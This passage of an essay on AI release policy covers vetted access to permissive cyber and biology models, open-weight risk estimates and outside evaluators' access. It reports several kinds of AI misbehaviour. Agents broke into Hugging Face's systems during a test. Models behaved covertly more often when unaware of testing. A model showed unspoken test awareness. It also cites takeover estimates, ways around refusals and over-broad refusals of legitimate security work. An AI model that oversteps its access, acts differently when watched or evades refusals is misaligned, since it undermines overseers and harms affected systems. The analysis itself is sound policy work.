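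Compared with a world without AI, x is probably higher for hacking than for biology. Compared with other models, x for hacking may fall quickly, since Anthropic expected many competitors to match Mythos within a year. Defenders also gain more from AI in hacking than in biology. CSIS notes that AI systems in a US government contest found 18 previously unknown flaws and produced 11 patches. If x is high but soon declines, a temporary restriction makes more sense, with early access for people who can fix flaws. A short delay is less likely to be enough in biology, because vaccines and screening take longer to improve.

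### When several developers could release

One developer's careful assessment won't determine whether a model is released if others have an equivalent one. Suppose five developers have such a model, releasing it would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. With twenty developers, the chance of a release would be about 88%.

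Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula for the chance that at least one holder errs, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of holders and p is each one's independent chance of error. The problem can arise even if nobody is greedy or reckless. The developer who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

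The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Developers who read the same evaluations will tend to make the same mistakes, so 41% is probably too high for five well-informed companies acting in good faith. But the calculation leaves out commercial pressure to release, which would raise the figure.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that holders share their evidence, demand a larger margin of benefit before acting alone, or defer to an institution or a majority vote. They cite the journals' agreement to screen dangerous papers as a possible example of deference. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a decision, as the Paraphrase Project's most cautious reviewers effectively could. Requiring every holder's consent would therefore suppress too much.

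Many people who defied their colleagues turned out to be right, which is an objection to asking people to defer to their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that people who want to stop something should argue from its specific harms instead of appealing to conformity. It allows for special caution over weapons technology, but says that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. This reasoning seems wrong for AI models, because developers disagree about exactly how dangerous they are, and a mistaken release of weights can't be reversed.

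The unilateralist's curse also affects how a developer should provide vetted access. Giving evaluators copies of the weights increases the number of parties who could release them, while letting evaluators use the model on the developer's servers does not.

### Greenblatt's estimates for open weights

Few people have put numbers on this comparison, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). He wrote it after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons.

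Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than would occur in a world with no such open models and with good safeguards on closed ones. Most of the deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is only 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest must come from a higher probability or from worse pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per death, the annual damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large.

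He nevertheless thought that release would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the larger danger of AI takeover. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take over at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain models, study their internal workings and use helpful-only versions. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. By his figures, open weights would save more lives than they take in a year if they reduced expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

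He did not advocate release, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he thought people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against it. His view would change for models that could speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without help, and probably for those that could help invent new biological weapons. These limits matter more now than in 2025, because the estimates were for much less capable models.

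A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit to safety research was quite uncertain but expected it to grow. He said the benefit would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access. Much of his case for open weights is therefore a case for vetted access, which could provide the same research with less risk of a pandemic, though it could not raise public awareness as much.

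### Objections to the arithmetic

A reader of Greenblatt's essay thought 0.1% seemed too low and asked how he had arrived at it. The essay gives no derivation, and critics can fairly say that a precise-looking result built on such numbers is still a guess. But a developer who releases a model without writing down any numbers is still assuming that the added harm is tolerable, and others can challenge that assumption more easily when it is stated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a company state the most risk it will accept in each field, ideally as probabilities and severities.

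The estimates can also be less arbitrary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks specific attacks, such as ransomware against a small business, into steps and estimates each step first without AI and then with it. The difference is the marginal risk. Experts may still disagree, but they will be disagreeing about a particular step. An exact figure is often unnecessary. In the invented example, it is enough to know whether x is above or below 0.15.

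People with a stake in the result choose many of the inputs. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay found it suspicious that leading AI companies, and employees with large shareholdings, agree that open models would lead to catastrophe. A closed developer gains if governments restrict its open competitors, but it also gains from a low estimate for its own model. Ho and Berg warn that companies have an incentive to under-report biological risks or test for them inadequately. Developers of open models have the same incentive, since they need x to be low. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that scholars are likely to be biased in favour of their own fields. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to have outsiders estimate x, which they can do only if someone gives them the model.

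The hardest objection concerns catastrophes, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh every other risk and benefit. Greenblatt's estimates show that this can happen on both sides, since a possible pandemic counts against release and a possible AI takeover counts in favour of it. Two honest analysts could reach opposite conclusions because they chose different values for a probability that nobody can check.

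In the invented example, raising the harm tenfold to 100,000 lowers the threshold for public release from 0.15 to 0.015. At that level of harm, vetted access is still worth 20 even if x is 1. If the harm were a million, vetted access would be better than secrecy only when x was below 0.14, unless the developer could reduce the chance of misuse by vetted people well below 0.05%. For the most dangerous versions, recipients' security therefore matters as much as their purpose.

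When the probabilities are this uncertain, it also matters which mistakes a developer can correct. Because nobody can recall open weights, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of open models set more conservative warning thresholds. In the original example, a developer that starts with vetted access and learns that x is zero has lost 30 units of benefit while it waited, but one that starts with public release and learns that x is 1 is permanently 165 units worse off than under vetted access.

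## How companies give permissive versions to vetted users

Vetted access did well in the invented example because the assumed chance of misuse was only 0.05%. A real company has to keep that chance low by choosing its users carefully, watching what they do and cutting off those who break the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI run such programs for computer security, and OpenAI also runs one for biology.

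Security workers want these schemes because the ordinary models refuse so much of their work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how a safety classifier labelled his coding session as cyber work in September. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through its answer, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web-search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. He applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program the same day, and the company approved him.

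### Applying to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic divided the program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
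| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses, wants Red Team Access. One administrator applies for the whole firm, shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, handles the identity checks.

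The firm then has to show that it does this work. Either public credit for finding a software flaw or a recognised testing accreditation is enough. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work.

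The firm must also attest that its logins resist phishing, that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days, and that its staff work on devices it controls, with limits on outgoing network traffic. It must run background checks too. These conditions are aimed at thieves as much as at dishonest applicants, since a stolen account would let an attacker use the permissive model under somebody else's name. Because an attestation is only a promise, Anthropic relies more on the firm's honesty here than it does for the identity documents. Defense Access requires less, but from 15 December its users will also need phishing-resistant logins and must stop using long-lived keys.

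Once approved, the firm can use its access only on its own systems. Work for clients needs a second approval, usually as a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate Claude and the client sees only finished results that the staff have reviewed. Penetration testers work mainly for clients, so the first approval alone is of little use to them. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that run Claude in the background, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the permissive model themselves.

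Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious person who can prompt a model directly can try to steer it towards an attack, while somebody who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to work with. This distinction seems right, and it is more careful than those in most of the older norms. For example, a journal that publishes a dangerous method can't limit readers to its harmless results.

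Anthropic normally requires program participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos can keep their exemption for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so only exempt organisations can use the program there. Anthropic has presumably examined the exempt organisations closely, but it can see less of what they do afterwards.

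The program loosens only the cyber safeguards. Biology filters stay on in every tier, and Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

#### Grounds for refusal

The October edition of the help page, also titled Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, lists the main reasons an organisation might not get access: its main business is not defence, Anthropic cannot confirm who it is and what it does, or it does not meet the tier's requirements. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes.

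The last thing Anthropic considers is the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. An honest security firm could therefore be refused access because of its country's laws. The concern is reasonable, since a government that can order a firm to cooperate can get round any check on the firm's character. But the firm can't change those laws, and Anthropic publishes no list of countries that would tell it whether to apply.

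Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days. Those who qualify for a lower tier get access to it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth in collaboration with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Operating such a system isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic picked the existing members of Project Glasswing by hand, and they move into this tier without new approval for current models.

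### One model with several settings

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have been one model with different safeguards since the first pair appeared in June 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 calls them "two configurations" of a new model, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reports that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 sent certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, which wasn't capable enough to complete the dangerous ones. It also sent Opus 4.8 some requests that could help a competitor copy the model's abilities.

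Since October, Anthropic has adjusted the model's cyber safeguards to the user's tier. The same model can run as Fable for the public and as Mythos at three levels of permissiveness. Knowing that a company has Mythos is therefore less informative than it used to be, since the company might be able to analyse malware but not write an attack tool.

### Trusted Access for Cyber, from February to November

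OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for security work. Verified users would meet fewer obstacles, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI pointed out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the software's owner or from someone planning to attack it, so the company needs to know who is asking.

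In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. It warned that it might restrict customers who didn't want it to keep records of their requests, especially if they used the model through another company's platform. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure.

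By August, security workers were still complaining about refusals. OpenAI split access into two tiers named after Daybreak, its wider security programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model without the filters that normally screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red gives them a model trained for security work, which at that time was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often each version responds to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

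| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the model's training already made it refuse nearly everything. Blue users may still notice a large difference in simpler work, which the test leaves out. To serve people who do advanced work, OpenAI had to train another model, so it now has a second set of weights that someone might try to steal. The test measures whether a model complies with requests, not how well it carries them out. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, possibly because its reports were shorter.

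Both Daybreak tiers are open to approved individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, and since September it has required individuals to log in with a physical security key. It also advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and specify which systems an agent may access, because a model may go beyond an honest user's instructions, which vetting can't prevent.

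#### Tighter limits for Astra

Access stopped widening, at least for a while, with the next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's risk scale. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits across many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

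OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but reserve advanced security work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It had trained the general version to resist misuse more strongly. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could review code for security but would not create exploits.

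GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, came out in November and also has the Critical rating. OpenAI gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers and said the rest would get it later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research tools.

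GPT-6 Cyber is much more capable than GPT-5.5-Cyber was, so giving it to the wrong users would do more harm. OpenAI's gradual release is therefore sensible, although it means that passing the identity check no longer guarantees access to the best model.

### GPT-Rosalind and biology

OpenAI relies on vetting even more heavily in biology. In April it launched GPT‑Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and related research, with customers including Moderna and Amgen (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). At first only qualified companies in the United States could apply, but since September eligible organisations anywhere have been able to. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight of their work, and be able to restrict the model to approved users.

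The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes vetting as the "primary safeguard". Unlike OpenAI's widely available models, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers as the model produces them. Classifiers and specialist reviewers look for signs of misuse, and OpenAI can then restrict or close the customer's access.

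If a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory got a harmful protocol from the model, OpenAI could close the account but could not take back the protocol, and no patch could limit the damage.

The added danger is probably modest for this model. It scored 63.4% on OpenAI's test of applied life-sciences research, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and 53.3% compared with 44.1% on finding errors in laboratory protocols. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a virology test, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology. Like the earlier cyber models, it is mainly a reduced-safeguard version. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a model that was far better at virology than the public one.

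A related programme, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, offers sponsored access to developers of tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. An early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also extended access to selected US and allied government partners with public-health and biodefence missions, and to CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemics. The programme comes close to what the bird flu reviewers wanted in 2012, a way for health officials and researchers to get sensitive material that the public can't have. Such a system exists now because a company can run it on its own servers without first persuading governments to build one.

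### When the US government chose the customers

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the federal government also helped decide who could use the companies' models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced AI systems for national-security risks, for up to 30 days before public release. The order called participation voluntary, and officials had not finished developing the framework by the end of the month.

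Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so the order was in effect a ban. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of security workers and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

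This decision has a certain logic, even though it looks backwards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the officials were choosing between filtered access for millions of strangers and less filtered access for a few known organisations. If they doubted that the filters would work, access for the few organisations was the smaller risk. But they may not have had good reason to doubt the filters. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the security company Corridor, said that "pretty much nobody" in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

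On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It complied but objected to making government approval of customers the "long-term default", and it expected wider access within weeks.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, who he said had come to Washington and alarmed everyone about Mythos. Both complaints have some merit. Anthropic had told officials that its model was dangerous, so it should have expected them to act. But neither a company nor the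 customers who lose a model they were using can prepare for a review that has no published criteria.

The restrictions on the general models were temporary. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary production by 10 August, and by October Anthropic was listing Fable 5.1 among its generally available models. OpenAI acted under its own safety framework when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August.

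The government still helps review applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. This role makes more sense because officials may know whether an organisation is really authorised to test a flight system, and a refusal affects one applicant instead of every customer. But the government also has an interest in breaking into foreign systems, so foreign applicants have little reason to assume the review is neutral.

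### Complaints about access

The most common complaint is that the companies block legitimate work. A typical example is the April blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), which recounts how Claude's new guardrails interrupted a security tester who wanted help finding patterns in code. At the time, only organisations hand-picked by Anthropic could use Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

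The companies largely admit that their safeguards block some legitimate use. Anthropic's managers told TechSpot that they had set Fable's filters to block too much and that some harmless questions would go to the older model, but argued that only this level of caution could justify a wide release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also stop some defenders from fixing weaknesses. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin replied that without proper safeguards the same abilities would make attackers more effective. Ordinary users were annoyed too. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologised for Astra's staggered release and promised broader access soon.

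#### Independent researchers

Bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to the companies responsible, object to how Anthropic divides access. It admits them to Defense Access, which covers checking that a flaw is real, but exploit development falls under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals regardless of their record. A researcher who must build a full exploit to prove that a flaw is serious may therefore be blocked, while a less experienced employee of an accredited firm is not.

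Anthropic's rule, which excludes people without an employer, is easy to administer because organisations can run background checks and control their employees' devices, which individuals mostly can't do. But much of the skill in this field belongs to people who work alone. OpenAI accepts individuals into Daybreak Red and requires a physical security key, which shows that companies can choose to admit them but doesn't prove that OpenAI's approach is safe.

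OpenAI argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said access should depend on objective criteria that it could increasingly check automatically. At the time, The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described a market splitting between invitation-only groups and broad access with verification. OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from anyone with a paid plan, and OpenAI gives its strongest security model to selected customers first.

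#### Foreign applicants

Foreign users faced the strictest limits in June, when the US government excluded people by nationality regardless of what they were doing. The companies' own rules are less strict, and both companies have widened them. Rosalind is no longer limited to American customers, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad. A foreign hospital that wants its network tested can also hire an approved firm. But Anthropic may accept one firm and refuse an equally careful one from another country because of what their governments could compel them to do.

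#### Large firms

Large security companies get the permissive models early and can build them into products that smaller defenders pay for. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Large companies are also more likely to have an audited security certificate or an annual report to show the reviewers, and staff to keep up with requirements that change every few months.

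Anthropic says that putting Mythos inside products people already use is the fastest way to help hospitals and utilities, most of which would never apply for access themselves. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Access through existing products helps a hospital that needs a patch, but not a small company that wants to build a competing product and can't get approval to let its customers prompt the model.

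Anthropic and OpenAI also have a financial stake in these decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells access has a reason to approve big customers and little reason to spend time checking hobbyists. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and was working to reduce these errors. It gave no error rate, and it has made no comparable statement about approving applicants it should have rejected.

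### What is known about misuse

There is very little public evidence on whether approved users leak or misuse these models. The companies say they monitor these users and can revoke their access, but their programme pages and announcements don't include figures for users investigated, users removed or accounts stolen.

In the best-known accident with a permissive model, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test with production safeguards off. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber played no part. The incident is a reason to worry about what such models may do, but because no customer was involved, it is not evidence of how well the companies choose their users.

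Companies' silence about misuse by vetted users could mean that nothing has gone wrong, that they have handled cases privately, or that they haven't noticed them. They could miss cases because a skilled attacker at an approved firm would send much the same requests as a colleague doing an authorised test. Without a count of the cases, outsiders can't tell whether the chance of misuse is closer to 0.05% or 2%. At 2%, vetted access would lose much of its advantage over public release.

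### Compared with independent review in biology

American rules for biology research now require, at least on paper, more independent review than OpenAI or Anthropic provides. Committee members must be free of conflicts of interest, and a central review body reports publicly every year. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Anthropic's staff decide who gets Defense and Red Team Access.

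A biology committee assesses a particular experiment, including whether a safer version would do, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mainly assess the applicant and the general type of work. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't review individual tests itself, which would be impossible at the speed people use these models. The companies' approval is therefore closer to a licence to keep dangerous materials than to permission for an experiment.

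Companies can supervise approved work more closely than research funders can. They can monitor requests as they arrive and withdraw access within minutes, whereas a funder usually learns what happened in a laboratory from the people who work there. Companies also decide faster, which matters because a defender whose network is under attack can't wait three months. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, while biology's central review body has 90, though some of this difference arises because the companies ask easier questions.

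The schemes could borrow biology's audits and annual reports without making applicants wait longer than they do now. An outside auditor could check a sample of the companies' past approvals and refusals, and the companies could publish how many users they had removed and why.

Biology's own oversight compares less favorably in the case of GPT-Rosalind. The July policy exempts most computational work, so when a scientist designs a biological agent with the model, OpenAI's reviewers and the scientist's employer may be the only ones checking.

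## What outside evaluators receive and why they need it

When a public model refuses to tell a tester how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to give a useful answer or was trained not to give one. The difference matters because people get past refusals. Bowen and colleagues list the usual ways: jailbreak prompts, retraining the model through a service the developer sells, and stealing the weights.

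Test scores can also hide the difference between refusing and not knowing. Suppose a model could answer 70% of a set of hazardous questions but refuses half of them at random. It scores 35%, the same as a model that attempts every question but can answer only 35% of them. Counting refusals separately helps only when the model refuses openly. Developers also train models to give unhelpful answers to some requests, and a tester could easily mistake these for ignorance. Testing a helpful-only model with the safety classifiers off removes most of this confusion.

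Bowen and colleagues showed how far knowledge and refusal can diverge in four models that were current in early 2025. They had no unrestricted versions, so they tested the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

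| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Judged only by its refusals, o1 would have seemed as safe as the Claude and Gemini models, but it knew more and so would have been more useful to someone who got past those refusals. A test of knowledge alone would have missed that GPT-4o complied at least three times as often as o1. The sample was only 39 requests and the models are obsolete, so only the pattern matters. Multiple-choice questions can show that a model knows some chemistry, but to find out whether an agent can break into a network, testers have to let it try, and the public version may refuse.

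Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results both before and after they apply safeguards. A developer can use the unrestricted result to judge how carefully to guard the weights and whether publishing them would be dangerous, and the safeguarded result to help decide whether to offer the model on its own servers. One objection is that if the unrestricted model can't do serious harm, nobody needs to know how often the public version refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that a later model may be able to do harm, and its developer will need to know by then whether the refusals work.

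Making a helpful-only version also gives thieves another file to steal. Bowen and colleagues give the rather general answer that good security and restricted access can deal with this. The extra file adds less risk than it seems to, since thieves could strip the refusals from the ordinary weights.

Removing refusals doesn't solve every measurement problem, because some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes its experiment on OpenAI's o3 model in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When researchers removed the parts of the model's written reasoning that mentioned a possible test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators who can only send questions can't run this experiment, because they can't edit the model's reasoning.

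Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it suspects a test, either. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo has a business interest in deeper access, but these results support its case for that access when testing a model for deception, though they matter less when testing its knowledge of virology.

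### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluator access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What this helps them measure | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Question the model, including helpful-only and earlier versions, read its reasoning, and switch classifiers on or off | What the model can do without refusals, and how much protection the filters add | A dishonest evaluator could use the helpful-only model in an attack |
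| 2 (grey-box) | Retrain the model on their own data, see the probability it gives each possible next word, and see how the classifiers respond | Abilities that questions alone don't bring out, with more precise results from fewer trials | Leaks of bypass methods, and clues to the model's size and design |
| 3 (white-box) | View and change the model's internal states, and examine the classifiers directly | Hidden behaviour that never appears in the answers | Evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

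Developers also share more information at each higher level. Evaluators get the model's standing instructions and a list of the sensitive topics in its training data at the first level, and the company's full internal test reports at the third. Charnock and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for the third, because evaluators need time to use deeper access.

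The levels are numbered by how far into the model evaluators can see, not by how much harm they could do with it. A helpful-only model belongs to the first level, but it is probably what an attacker would most want to use. Some of the access added at higher levels is a greater threat to the company's trade secrets than to the public. A developer should therefore run security checks on first-level evaluators too, rather than treating them as low-risk.

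Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts that log their activity. Such accounts would not stop an agent from leaving its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues consider the second level already practical. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the third level on a closed model.

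### What companies and governments have arranged

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, compared outside testing at eight companies, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. It listed no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Four of the other five companies described the deepest access they had given outside testers.

| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest testing period | Who controls publication |
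|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2–3 weeks | The company reviews results from before release; evaluators can publish their own tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off, but not helpful-only | 3–5 weeks | Google's staff wrote internal reports on the results |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks | The company reviews results first |
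| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given | Evaluators can publish after release |

The institute named Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute as the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not record which safeguards were on.

Outsiders can't easily check these answers. xAI and Z.ai reported some of the most generous terms, but xAI named no evaluators and Z.ai named only an academy under a Chinese ministry. Charnock and colleagues, working from public documents, found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. That finding is hard to reconcile with xAI's answer.

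OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside specialists in hacking and biology tested models with and without safeguards. The company also asked a panel of biology experts to work through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice compared with an expert.

OpenAI instead had its own staff retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Outsiders reviewed the method and results rather than repeating the work, because few of them had the equipment or expertise to do that. OpenAI changed the retraining in response to their comments. But such reviewers depend on the results the company gives them, so they can find a flaw in the method more easily than a missing result.

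Many evaluators have had little time to test models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model and spot checks. The evaluator METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. The UK institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 that November and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 the following winter. Apollo got its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had eight days for GPT-5.5. Many companies disclose no dates, so these cases may not be typical.

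US government testers also get versions with safeguards off. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had already renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

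By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is progress since early 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that governments and independent evaluators mostly tested safeguarded versions. "Frequently" allows for exceptions, which NIST's announcement doesn't identify. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where staff can presumably compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

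In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The EU Code of Practice

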